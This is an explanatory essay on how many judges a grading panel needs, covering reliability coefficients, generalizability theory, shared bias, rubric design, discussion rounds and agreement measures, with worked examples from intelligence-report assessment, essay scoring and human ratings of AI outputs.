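After American intelligence failures before the 9/11 attacks and over Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring intelligence agencies to adopt standards for analysis. Under the resulting standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue clearly, among other things. An office under the Director of National Intelligence checks reports against these standards, using a detailed rubric and several assessors. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether assessors can apply the standards reliably, so they conducted one, *Better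 Together* (2019).

Marcoci and colleagues recruited fifteen judges through a University of Melbourne mailing list. All had or were studying for a research degree in the arts or humanities and had marked essays before, but none had used the rubric. Over four working days, which began with two hours of training, each judge graded the same 64 reports under supervision and without discussing them. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. Their writers included junior analysts from an intelligence organisation, people who had answered Facebook advertisements, and staff who were developing the online platform that everyone wrote on. The researchers left out one of the rubric's nine criteria, because it required knowledge of earlier analyses, and added up each judge's marks on the other eight.

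They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a coefficient computed from variance components. Their version counts differences in the judges' severity as error, so E includes them in this example. This version suits an office that divides reports among its assessors.

| Judges | Spearman-Brown, from r = .366 | Measured ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | .366 | .268 to .495 |
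| 2 | .54 | .498 | .196 to .799 |
| 3 | .63 | .608 | .416 to .800 |
| 15 | .90 | .897 | .846 to .936 |

The accuracy of these predictions is weaker support for the formula than it seems. The ICCs for one judge and for fifteen come from the same variance estimates, and the definition of the ICC includes the Spearman-Brown formula, so those two figures had to fit it. For smaller panels, Marcoci and colleagues computed a coefficient for every possible group of a given size (455 for trios) and took the mean.

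The small shortfall for two and three judges is probably a side effect of that averaging. The Spearman-Brown curve flattens as r rises, so groups with low agreement lower the mean more than groups with high agreement raise it. For example, two pairs of judges with single-judge reliabilities of .166 and .566 have a mean of .366, for which the formula gives a two-judge reliability of .54. Applying the formula to each pair separately gives .28 and .72, which average .50. A more direct test would split the judges into two panels of seven and correlate the panels' average grades. The formula predicts a correlation of about .80, or slightly more because differences in severity between the panels don't affect a correlation.

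With the measured single-judge reliability of .366, the office would need .80 × .634 / (.366 × .20) = 6.9 judges, or seven in practice, to reach a reliability of .80. That estimate is uncertain, and the office would need eleven judges at the low end of its interval (.268) or five at the high end (.495).

Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three assessors. They follow a convention that calls an ICC from .60 to .74 "good", and the average for three judges barely qualifies. The interval for three judges, .416 to .800, mainly reflects how much one trio differs from another. An office that hires three people could get a trio whose grades are mostly noise or one as reliable as an average panel of seven, and it will not know which without a reliability study of its own. At the average of .608, a second trio would agree on about 71 per cent of the reports in the better half. Three is therefore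 a reasonable minimum for spotting weak reports, but seven would be a better number if the grade on a single report has consequences for its author. (Dropping one of the rubric's criteria raised the reliability of three judges almost as much as doubling their number.)

The figure of .366 may not apply to the office's own work. Real intelligence problems are harder to assess than self-contained ones, and professional assessors may be more consistent than newcomers. The figure also depends on how much the reports differ in quality, and these seem to have varied a great deal. Other users of the platform had rated 40 of them, with scores from 10 to 85 out of 100. Reports from trained analysts who all follow the same directive probably vary less. If the repeatable variance were half as large and the judges were just as noisy, r would fall from .366 to .22, and a reliability of .80 would take fourteen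 judges instead of seven.

### Finding the number with a pilot

Because r depends on the particular judges, items and questions, an organisation usually has to estimate it with a pilot. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) gives a good example of how to do this. In the test, AI models turn a given shape into an original drawing, and people rate the drawings for creativity. The raters were online workers rather than experts, but the arithmetic is the same.

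One study of drawings aimed for a panel reliability of at least .75. A pilot with 30 drawings gave a single-judge reliability of .33, at which seven judges would be enough. Because 30 drawings give an imprecise estimate, the study used the lower end of the range that the pilot supported, .21, and collected twelve ratings per drawing. In the full study, the average of twelve ratings had a reliability of .80, which implies a single-judge reliability of about .25. At that level, seven judges would have given only .70, below the target. This comparison is approximate because the coefficients in the pilot and the full study treat severity differently. Planning from the pilot's best estimate would have been an easy mistake to make, because an estimate that is high by chance makes a small panel look sufficient.

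Numbers from other studies are a poor substitute for a pilot. Hirschi and Kang, in *How many raters should be enough*, analysed ratings of how easy language learners are to understand. For a reliability of .90, they recommend about 15 trained judges or 50 untrained ones recruited online, but their own variance figures don't support the 50. Differences between speech samples made up 36.7 per cent of the variance for the trained judges and 40.7 per cent for the untrained ones. If these proportions are used as r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 16 trained judges or 14 untrained ones.

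The trained and untrained judges heard different speech samples, so the figures don't show that untrained judges are better. The untrained judges heard 24 samples chosen to cover a wide range of ability, including four native speakers. The trained judges heard 31 learners from a single study. Judges agree more easily on who is hard to understand when some of the speakers are native. The effect seems to be even stronger for ratings of accent, where the same calculation gives 73 trained judges but only seven untrained ones. An organisation that used either number with different speech samples would probably hire too many or too few judges.

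### More judges or more work

Everything so far concerns grading particular items, but the sponsor often wants to judge whoever or whatever produced them, such as an analyst, a student or an AI system. In that case, adding judges cannot correct for an unlucky sample of work, as with the science tasks in California.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, helps researchers choose between using more judges and collecting more pieces of work from each person. In a generalizability study, several judges grade several pieces by each person, and the researcher estimates how much of the variance in grades comes from each source. In a decision study, the researcher then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

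In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan works through an invented example in which judges grade essays written in response to set prompts.

| Source of variance | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between writers | .25 |
| Differences in difficulty between prompts | .06 |
| Differences in severity between judges | .02 |
| Writers doing better on some prompts than on others | .15 |
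| Judges leaning towards particular writers | .04 |
| Judges being harsher on particular prompts | .00 |
| Everything left over | .12 |

If every writer answers the same t prompts and the same k judges grade all the essays, the difficulty of the prompts and the severity of the judges do not change the writers' order. The reliability of the ranking is then

.25 / (.25 + .15/t + .04/k + .12/(tk))

With three prompts and two judges, reliability is .74. If the sponsor compares writers with a fixed pass mark instead of with one another, prompt difficulty and judge severity also matter, and reliability falls to .68.

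Suppose the budget allows twelve readings per writer. The formula gives very different results for different ways of spending it:

| Prompts | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | .60 |
| 2 | 6 | .73 |
| 3 | 4 | .78 |
| 4 | 3 | .80 |
| 6 | 2 | .82 |
| 12 | 1 | .80 |

Adding prompts helps more than adding judges in this example because writers' relative standing varies far more from prompt to prompt (.15) than from judge to judge (.04). But a single judge reading twelve essays does slightly worse than two judges reading six, because that judge's liking for certain writers affects all twelve.

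The Spearman-Brown formula does not work for this kind of trade-off. Brennan shows that if the number of prompts increases from three to six and the same two judges score them all, the formula predicts that reliability will rise from .74 to .85. The actual figure is .82, because adding prompts does not reduce the effect of the two judges' leanings. A sponsor can reduce that effect without adding reading time by assigning a different pair of judges to each prompt. With three prompts, six judges then share the work that two did before, and reliability rises from .74 to .76.

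In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two replies to emails, and two experienced examiners graded all 120 pieces from 0 to 6. With two examiners and two tasks of each kind, reliability was .81. Adding a third examiner would raise it very little. A single examiner would need four tasks of each kind to reach .80.

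The study's variance estimates also show that if each student wrote only one story and one email, reliability could be no higher than .78, even with an unlimited number of examiners. With two examiners and two tasks of each kind, the estimated reliability is .81. Doubling the examiners would raise it to .84, and doubling the tasks would raise it to .87. These figures are rough because they are based on thirty students and two examiners. They also don't account for the expense or difficulty of adding tasks or examiners, and an hour of a student's time may be harder to get than an hour of an examiner's.

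Examiner agreement alone would have made emails look more dependable than stories. On a single piece, the correlation between two examiners' scores was about .85 for emails and .75 for stories. But when Song and colleagues also counted variation in a student's performance between tasks as error, the figure fell to .54 for emails and .57 for stories. The examiners agreed very well about each email, but a student's performance on one email poorly predicted their performance on the next.

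Song and colleagues also had seven AI models grade the pieces, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a second AI judge to a panel of one human and one AI judge made the email grades less reliable. The AI grades were much noisier than the human ones, and because each judge had an equal vote, the addition cut the human share of the grade from a half to a third. These models are now old, but a human judge who is much worse than the others can also make the average worse, unless the organisation gives that judge less weight.

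Researchers also have to choose between more items and more judges when they compare two AI systems by having people rate their outputs. They commonly collect three to five ratings per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used simulations to estimate how many ratings such comparisons need. They drew samples from existing datasets in which many people had rated the same conversations or comments. One simulated system reproduced the human ratings, and another did the same with 30 per cent of its responses scrambled. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a statistical test could distinguish the two.

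That number rose when the simulation accounted for the same people rating many items. For social media comments rated for toxicity, it rose from 500 to 2,500 when the test compared how often each system matched the most common human rating. A rater who finds swearing harmless will be lenient on every comment that contains it, so twenty ratings from that person carry less information than single ratings from twenty people. Treating one person's ratings as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Hutchings and Raine found the same fault in early studies of medical panels.

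The best way to divide the ratings depended on what the researchers measured. One rating on each of 2,500 comments worked best for comparing how often each system matched a comment's most common rating. Twenty ratings on each of 50 comments worked best for comparing how closely each system reproduced the whole spread of opinion, presumably because a single rating can't show a spread. But for a set of conversations rated for safety, Pandita and colleagues found that 40 ratings on each of 125 conversations worked best for matching the most common rating.

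The number of judges needed depends first on whether the conclusion is about the items or their producer. If the agency must decide whether to send one particular report to a minister, having more judges grade that report will help, but grading other reports will not. If it wants to know whether one analyst writes better reports than another, it will usually learn more from three judges who each read ten reports by both analysts than from ten judges who each read three.

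### How shared bias limits a larger panel

Even for a single item, shared bias limits how much more judges can help: reliability approaches 1, but validity stops short of it. For the mixed panel (T = .30, S = .10, E = .60) and the like-minded panel (T = .30, S = .30, E = .40) from the first section, the figures are:

| Judges | Mixed: reliability | Mixed: validity | Like-minded: reliability | Like-minded: validity |
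|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .55 | .60 | .55 |
| 3 | .67 | .71 | .82 | .64 |
| 10 | .87 | .81 | .94 | .68 |
| 100 | .99 | .86 | .99 | .70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .87 | 1.00 | .71 |

With a hundred judges, both panels have a reliability of .99. An organisation that looked only at reliability would think them equally good and nearly perfect.

Beyond about ten judges, making a panel more varied raises validity more than enlarging it. Suppose the mixed panel recruited more widely, so that half of its shared bias became private error (S = .05, E = .65). Ten such judges would have a validity of .85, which would take forty judges with the original mix.

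In 1978, Robin Hogarth asked how many experts one should consult when their opinions depend on one another. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe his approach, which uses a model from test theory to predict the validity of a group's average. In its standard form, where v is the average validity of the individual judges and r the average correlation between them,

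validity of the average = v × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

As k grows, the panel's validity approaches a ceiling of v/√r, which is .55/√.40, or .87, for the mixed panel. As in the first section, a panel's validity is this ceiling times the square root of its reliability, so a panel with a reliability of .80 has 89 per cent of the validity that any number of similar judges could provide, and one with .90 has 95 per cent. The organisation can reasonably use reliability to decide when to stop hiring judges, but not to work out how high the ceiling is.

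Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler expressed the same limit as a number of people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources whose errors go together is worth a smaller number of independent sources. When the judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the formula, as Broomell and Budescu give it, is

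equivalent number of independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ. On the mixed panel, a judge's departures from the target have a variance of .70, of which .10 is common to all the judges, so ρ is .10/.70, or .14. Three of these judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 4.4, and the limit is seven. On the like-minded panel, ρ is .43. Three of those judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 2.3, about the same as three judges on the mixed panel. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly when errors are dependent.

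The ρ in this formula is the correlation between judges' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their grades. The grades of two mixed judges correlate at .40, but mostly because both judges follow the target. Using .40 as ρ would suggest that no panel of such judges could be worth more than 2.5 independent ones, when the true limit is seven. To estimate the correlation between errors, the organisation has to know the right grades for at least some items.

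### A small panel from a divided profession

A small panel can be reliable on average over many items and still be a poor guide to the profession's view of the most contentious ones. Suppose an agency asks whether a report is good enough to publish, and 60 per cent of all qualified analysts would say yes while 40 per cent would say no. If the agency draws three analysts at random, all three will be on the majority side with probability .6³ = .216, and exactly two will be with probability 3 × .6² × .4 = .432. The panel's verdict therefore matches the profession's majority only 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single analyst's would. Two independent panels of this size would reach opposite verdicts 46 per cent of the time.

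Larger panels improve the odds slowly:

| Judges | Chance of matching a 60 per cent majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 41 | 90% |

A unanimous panel can still hold the minority view. If three judges are drawn at random from a profession split 60 to 40, all three will be on the majority side 21.6 per cent of the time and on the minority side 6.4 per cent of the time (.4³). The panel is therefore unanimous 28 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent of those unanimous verdicts (.064/.28) are the minority view. An agency director who hears that three experts agreed is unlikely to guess that the profession is split, let alone that most of it disagrees with them.

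When the judges split two to one, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge, because two opposing votes cancel. In those cases, the agency learns no more from paying three judges than it would from paying one.

The Marquis de Condorcet made this kind of calculation famous in the eighteenth century as an argument for large juries. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a larger jury is more likely to be right. In the example, however, a panel is "right" if it agrees with most of the profession. If the 60 per cent are mistaken about the report, a larger panel is more likely to make the same mistake. The calculation also assumes that the judges are drawn at random. Three analysts from an office that has adopted a common view count as only one draw.

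Three judges are enough for an easy question. If 95 per cent of analysts would say yes, the majority of three chosen at random will also say yes more than 99 per cent of the time. A batch made up mostly of easy reports can therefore give a high overall reliability even when the verdicts on its few disputed reports are close to random. A sponsor that wants to know how divided the profession is needs to estimate the proportion of analysts who would say yes, which takes a much larger sample. If analysts are split 60 to 40, the standard error of that proportion is 28 percentage points with three judges, 16 with nine and 5 with about a hundred.

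An organisation could save money by starting with three judges and adding more only if they disagree. This would work well on most questions, but on one where judges split 60 to 40, the first three would agree 28 per cent of the time and the process would stop too soon. When a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, it is safer to settle on the larger number of judges before anyone votes.

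## Training judges, writing the rubric and allowing discussion

Hiring more judges is expensive, so organisations also try to get closer agreement from the judges they already have. They train the judges, give them a rubric (a list of criteria with a description of each grade), or let them talk to each other. All of these can raise agreement, but they make the grades more valid only if the judges reach agreement by correcting mistakes rather than by giving up useful differences of opinion.

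Take the mixed panel of three again, with T = .30, S = .10 and E = .60, and suppose that training changes it in one of these ways:

| Effect of the training | T | S | E | Panel reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | .30 | .10 | .60 | .67 | .71 |
| Judges become equally severe | .30 | .10 | .60 | .67 | .71 |
| Judges lose half of their own error | .30 | .10 | .30 | .80 | .77 |
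| Judges swap half of their own error for the trainer's taste | .30 | .40 | .30 | .88 | .61 |

Equal severity brings the grades closer together but leaves validity unchanged when every judge grades every report. Validity rises when judges stop misreading the criteria. It falls when a trainer who happens to like short reports teaches three people to like them too. That training also produces the highest reliability in the table, so an organisation that judged its training by agreement alone would pick the worst option. (If the target is the trainer's own standard, the taste belongs in T.)

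### Forty-five minutes of practice

To tell good training from bad, an organisation needs a benchmark that the trainer has not influenced. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reports two experiments with such a benchmark. Postgraduates at two London universities graded intelligence reports with the same tradecraft rubric as the fifteen judges in the previous section. Members of the research team, who knew the intelligence problems well and had not used the rubric, rated each report's quality from 0 to 100, and the average of their ratings was the benchmark.

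In the first experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to read the rubric and then graded 27 reports, with three students to a report. In the second, 36 other students also practised. In groups of two or three, they read a sample report and agreed on its grades, which took 45 minutes, and then each student graded a new report alone. The reliability of three judges' average rose from .294 without practice to .612 with it. The correlation with the benchmark rose from .293 to .614. (The similarity of the two pairs of numbers is a coincidence.)

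The rise in reliability is the less trustworthy of the two results. The members of each practice group then graded the same report. If a group had settled on a lenient reading of the rubric, its report would get three high grades, and the intraclass correlation would be the same as if three judges had recognised a good report. The second experiment also used the thirteen reports on which students in the first had agreed least. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance, so new students might have agreed better even without practice. The estimate of .612 also has a wide 95 per cent interval, from −.101 to .894.

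The correlation with the benchmark is better evidence, because a group's leniency would tend to lower it and no one had coached the students in the research team's opinions. If practice had only reduced the students' own errors, the formula linking validity to reliability gives an expected correlation of .42 to .49, depending on whether one uses average or single grades. The actual correlation was .614, which is consistent with the students having also learned to look for the right things. But with thirteen reports, the interval around that figure runs from about .10 to .87, so the whole improvement could be chance.

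After practice, the students agreed more about how well reports expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, addressed implications and used visual material. They still disagreed a good deal about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the quality of the argument. Practice may have taught them what the criteria meant without making a difficult argument easier to assess. Even the fifteen judges, who practised on several sample reports, had a single-judge reliability of .366.

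Trainers are less likely to pass on their own tastes if trainees grade each sample alone before hearing the trainer's opinion, and if the trainer gives reasons that trainees can check in the text. If, after training, the trainees agree more with one another but no more with experts trained by someone else, they have probably learned the trainer's preferences.

### Dropping a criterion

The rubric's criterion on visual information caused much more disagreement among the fifteen judges than the other seven criteria did. When the researchers left it out of the total score, the reliability of a panel of three judges rose from .608 to .759. Doubling the panel to six judges would have raised it only slightly further, to .768.

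Whether such a deletion is wise depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose the average score from three judges varies across reports for four unrelated reasons: real differences in reasoning (variance .40), real differences in chart quality (.20), errors in grading the reasoning (.10) and errors in grading the charts (.15).

| | Reliability | Validity if the target is reasoning | Validity if the target is reasoning and charts |
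|---|---|---|---|
| With the chart criterion | .71 | .69 | .84 |
| Without it | .80 | .89 | .73 |

Dropping the visual-material criterion raises reliability by the same amount whatever the sponsor wants to measure. If the sponsor cares only about reasoning, the charts and the errors in grading them are both noise, and dropping the criterion removes them. But if good charts are part of the job, it also removes part of what the judges were supposed to grade. Even then, dropping a criterion can be worthwhile if its grades are almost entirely error. The deletion looks sensible in the fifteen-judge study, because the reports answered self-contained reasoning problems and the judges did not think visual material was critical to good reasoning. An agency that briefs ministers with maps should keep the criterion and improve it. The London students agreed more about visual material after 45 minutes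 of practice, so the problem may be fixable.

A criterion can also look expendable when judges agree on it perfectly well. The researchers checked how closely the marks on each criterion followed the marks on the others, and found two that hardly did: visual information and "makes accurate judgments and assessments". Leaving both out raised Cronbach's alpha, which here measures how far the criteria rise and fall together, from .61 to .71. But the average of fifteen judges' marks for accurate judgments was highly reliable, so the criterion was probably measuring something that the others missed. As van Gelder, a member of the same research group, points out, accurate judgment is at the very heart of good intelligence. An organisation that trims its rubric until all the criteria move together could end up deleting the one it most needs. (The grades for this criterion are "unclear", "conditioned"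 and "unconditioned", so judges may in practice have marked how plainly a report committed itself, and not whether it was right.)

Weighting the criteria is less drastic than deleting some of them. When equal marks are added up, a report with terrible logic can still score well by being excellent at everything else. Mark Burgman has proposed replacing the sum with a rule, for example that a report can be excellent overall only if its reasoning is excellent and everything else is at least good. Van Gelder finds this compelling but notes that somebody then has to choose the rule. Weighting doesn't always improve the grades. When Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to evidence and reasoning, the trained students' reliability was .491 instead of .612, and their correlation with the benchmark was .512 instead of .614. The weighted scheme also sorted the reports into just five categories, which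 may be why it did worse.

A rubric can create shared bias as well, because every judge on the panel uses the same one. One criterion asks whether a report properly distinguishes information from assumptions. A judge has to work out what the assumptions are to grade this well, which is hard, so a tired judge may just look for a heading that says "Assumptions". Some of the fifteen judges complained afterwards that they had been giving marks for headings, and that a report which explained a probability wrongly lost marks while one that gave no explanation could still get "fair". If all the judges grade by headings, their scores will agree closely even when the scores don't reflect how well the reports distinguish information from assumptions.

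### The attenuation paradox

Low reliability limits validity, but a more reliable grade is not necessarily more valid. In 1954, the psychologist Jane Loevinger described the attenuation paradox, in which making a test more reliable beyond a certain point can make it less valid.

Making a rubric more precise can raise its reliability but lower its validity, most clearly when its criteria are yes-or-no questions that are all equally hard. Suppose a rubric has ten such criteria, and a report passes each one if its quality, plus some luck specific to that criterion, is above the average for all reports. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve and vary equally, the number of passes has a reliability of .83 and correlates at .89 with quality. If the criteria are then rewritten so precisely that the luck disappears, every report of above-average quality passes all ten and every other report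 fails all ten. Reliability rises to 1, but the score now has only two values, and its correlation with quality drops to .80. With the luck, a slightly above-average report failed a few criteria and an outstanding one failed almost none, so their scores differed.

In the three-part model, this loss counts as shared bias because every judge rounds the same report in the same direction. An organisation can avoid it by using finer grades or by including some criteria that are easy to pass and some that are hard. Researchers also use Loevinger's term more loosely for the result of making a test more consistent by narrowing what it covers, as with the deleted chart criterion.

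### Rate, discuss, rate again

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a procedure that lets experts talk without losing their separate opinions. They wanted to know which patients should have a given operation, but clinical trials didn't cover most of the cases doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure.

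The organisers send each panellist a review of the evidence and a list of hypothetical patients, sometimes hundreds or thousands of them. Working alone, and usually without knowing who else is on the panel, the panellists rate the operation for each patient from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). They then meet for a day or two. Each panellist gets a sheet showing the distribution of everyone's ratings, with their own marked, and a moderator leads a discussion that concentrates on the disagreements, without pushing the panel towards consensus. Afterwards, the panellists individually rate the operation for every patient again.

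The discussion is meant to separate "real" disagreement about medicine from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from fatigue or misunderstanding. For example, panellists may disagree about patients with "mild angina" because some are picturing a milder form than others. The panel can then split the category and rate each form separately. This is a legitimate way to raise agreement, because the panellists had been rating different things. If they disagree while picturing the same patient, Fitch and colleagues want the final ratings to show it. They also advise moderators to ask a neutral question about how to treat such a patient, rather than asking an outlier to explain his or her rating.

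McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, studied a Dutch panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons. In both rounds, the panel rated two treatments for blocked heart arteries, angioplasty and bypass surgery, across 1,126 clinical situations. Agreement rose from the first round to the second. Most of the panel's verdicts stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite.

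That movement may owe less to persuasion than it seems to. Under the usual rules for a panel of nine, a treatment is "appropriate" if the median rating is 7 or more. But if at least three panellists rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, it is "uncertain", whatever the median. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 therefore produce a verdict of "uncertain", although the median is 7. If one panellist changes a 3 to a 4, perhaps out of politeness, the verdict becomes "appropriate". McDonnell and colleagues conclude that panellists used the method logically and consistently, which is evidence that they were careful but not that their ratings were accurate.

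Experts can also do both rounds by post. The English study in which GPs and mental health professionals rated treatments included 213 clinicians, in four postal groups and four groups that met. The postal groups' ratings were more reliable, both within groups and between them. But those groups were also much larger, as the numbers of participants imply about 42 people in each, compared with about 11 in each group that met. If single-judge reliability were .20, the Spearman-Brown formula would give .91 for the larger groups and .73 for the smaller ones from size alone. So the comparison doesn't show that meeting makes judgment worse. An organisation could have forty experts grade by post and invite a dozen of them to a meeting to explain their reasons.

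### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Discussion can raise agreement without adding any information. Suppose the three judges on the mixed panel see one another's grades and each moves halfway to the panel's average. The average doesn't change, so its validity is still .71 and its true reliability is still .67. But the correlation between two judges rises from .40 to .79. Anyone who put .79 into the Spearman-Brown formula would report a panel reliability of .92, which is far too high because each judge's grade now includes part of the other judges' errors.

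If two judges adopt all of the third's grades because that judge is confident or senior, agreement is perfect but validity drops to .55, the figure for a single judge. But if one analyst has noticed that a report relies on a source its agency has since withdrawn, and tells the others, all three judges' grades become more accurate. The second-round grades look much the same in both cases because they are close together.

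An organisation that lets its judges discuss their grades should keep the grades they gave beforehand, even if it bases its decisions on the later ones, because it can estimate how well the judges agree independently only from the earlier grades. Comparing the two sets also shows which judges changed their grades and towards whose. The organisation can later check whether the averages from before or after the discussion were closer to other experts' grades or to outcomes. The American office that checks intelligence reports has two raters discuss their assessments and agree on one, which a third rater then checks. If the office stores only the agreed assessment, it can't tell whether both raters saw the same faults or one gave way to the other.

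First-round reliability describes only the grades given before discussion. To find out how repeatable the panel's final verdicts are, the organisation would need a second panel to discuss the same items separately.

### An order of work

1. Remove authors' names, offices and other clues to who produced each item, so that reputation cannot influence the grades.
2. Give each judge the items in a different random order. If everyone reads them in the same order, fatigue affects the same items for every judge and becomes shared bias. With different orders, much of it averages out.
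3. Collect a complete set of grades from every judge before any of them talk or see one another's grades.
4. Discuss the items on which the judges differ most, and a few on which they agree, since they may all have missed the same thing. Then have each judge grade again alone.
5. Store both rounds under each judge's code, with a short note of the reason for any change.

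## Measuring agreement and reading the result

Once the judges hand in their separate first-round grades, the organisation can measure how closely they agree. Researchers use several coefficients for this, and they can give very different figures for the same grades. In one example below, the same set of verdicts yields .29 on one coefficient and .91 on another.

The choice of agreement measure depends first on the type of grade. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, distinguishes unordered categories, such as depression, neurosis and schizophrenia, from ordered ones, such as certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. A coefficient for ordered grades should give partial credit when two doctors choose "certain" and "probable", because they nearly agree, whereas two psychiatrists who choose neurosis and schizophrenia simply disagree. With measurements such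 as blood pressure, exact matches are too rare to be worth counting, so researchers look at variances instead.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same grade. With more judges, it is the share of matching pairs of judges, averaged over the items. A report that two analysts call acceptable and one calls poor counts as one matching pair out of three. Percent agreement is easy to explain, but judges who graded at random would also match sometimes. Chance matches are more common when near misses count as matches, and Stemler warns that this can inflate agreement on short scales. Two judges who picked grades from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52 per cent of the time.

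Most other coefficients for categories correct for chance with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

| Coefficient | Type of grade | Allowance for chance or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two judges | Uses each judge's own share of grades in each category |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades, two judges | The same, with partial credit for near misses |
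| Fleiss's kappa | Categories, three or more judges, who may change from item to item | Pools the shares of all the judges |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any type of grade and any number of judges, even with grades missing | Compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement expected if the grades were shuffled among items |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, two or more judges | Assumes little chance agreement when most items fall into one category |
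| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical grades | Compares the variance between items with the total variance |

Researchers can treat grades from 1 to 5 as ordered categories or as numbers. Gwet recommends a weighted coefficient whenever the possible grades are fixed in advance, and the ICC for measurements. Many researchers use the ICC for both. The choice often matters little, because a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size is close to the ICC for absolute agreement.

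### Four judges and six items

The ICC has several versions, which AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation* explains using grades that Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss published in 1979:

| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 |

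Judge 2 is harsher than judge 1 by 4 to 7 points on every item, but both give their highest grade to item 5 and their lowest to item 2. An analysis of variance attributes 2.56 of the variance in a single grade to differences between items, 5.24 to differences in severity and 1.02 to everything else. Consistency ignores severity, while absolute agreement counts it as error:

consistency = 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) = .71

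absolute agreement = 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02) = .29

Consistency is enough when every judge grades every item and only the order matters. The organisation needs absolute agreement if the judges divide the items among themselves or compare each grade with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, judge 1 would pass all six items and judge 2 only one. (Even when judges agree well enough to divide the work, Stemler suggests that two judges with a hundred scripts both grade about thirty of them, to check that they haven't drifted apart.)

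These figures are for a single judge's grade. Averaging all four judges divides the severity and leftover variances by four, as in the Spearman-Brown formula, so consistency rises to .91 and absolute agreement to .62. One paper could correctly report an ICC of .91 for these grades and another .29, so readers can't interpret an ICC without knowing which version the paper used.

The organisation also has to decide whether to treat its judges as random or fixed. If they are random, these four are a sample from a larger population, and the coefficient is an estimate for other judges from that population. If they are fixed, the result applies only to these four, according to AgreeStat. The usual formulas give the same values, .71 and .29, either way.

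Some studies use a different set of judges for each item, so researchers can't separate the judges' severity from other noise. Under this design, the same 24 grades would give an ICC of .17 for one judge and .44 for the average of four.

It also helps to look at disagreements in points. For each item, a Bland-Altman plot shows the difference between two judges' grades against their average grade. Judge 4 grades 2.3 points higher than judge 3 on average, and most of the differences should fall between −1.2 and 5.8. AgreeStat recommends the plot for a first look, because it handles only two judges at a time.

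For a given total number of grades, AgreeStat finds that about five judges give the most precise estimate of the ICC. With 140 grades to collect, five judges grading 28 items give a more precise estimate than ten judges grading 14. This advice is only about measuring reliability, and the average of five judges may still not be reliable enough to use.

### Ninety-two per cent agreement

Suppose two judges sort 100 reports into acceptable and poor. Both call 90 acceptable and 2 poor. They disagree on the other 8, and each judge calls 4 of those poor. They agree on 92 per cent of the reports.

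Each judge called 94 reports acceptable and 6 poor. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on .94 × .94 + .06 × .06 = .887 of the reports. Their observed agreement was .92, so Cohen's kappa is (.92 − .887)/(1 − .887), or .29. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × .94 × .06 = .113, which gives (.92 − .113)/(1 − .113), or .91.

Now suppose the batch is balanced, so that the judges agree that 46 reports are acceptable and 46 are poor, and again split evenly on the other 8.

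| | 90 acceptable, 2 poor | 46 acceptable, 46 poor |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | .29 | .84 |
| Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha | .29 | .84 |
| AC1 | .91 | .84 |
| When one judge says "poor", the other agrees | 33% | 92% |

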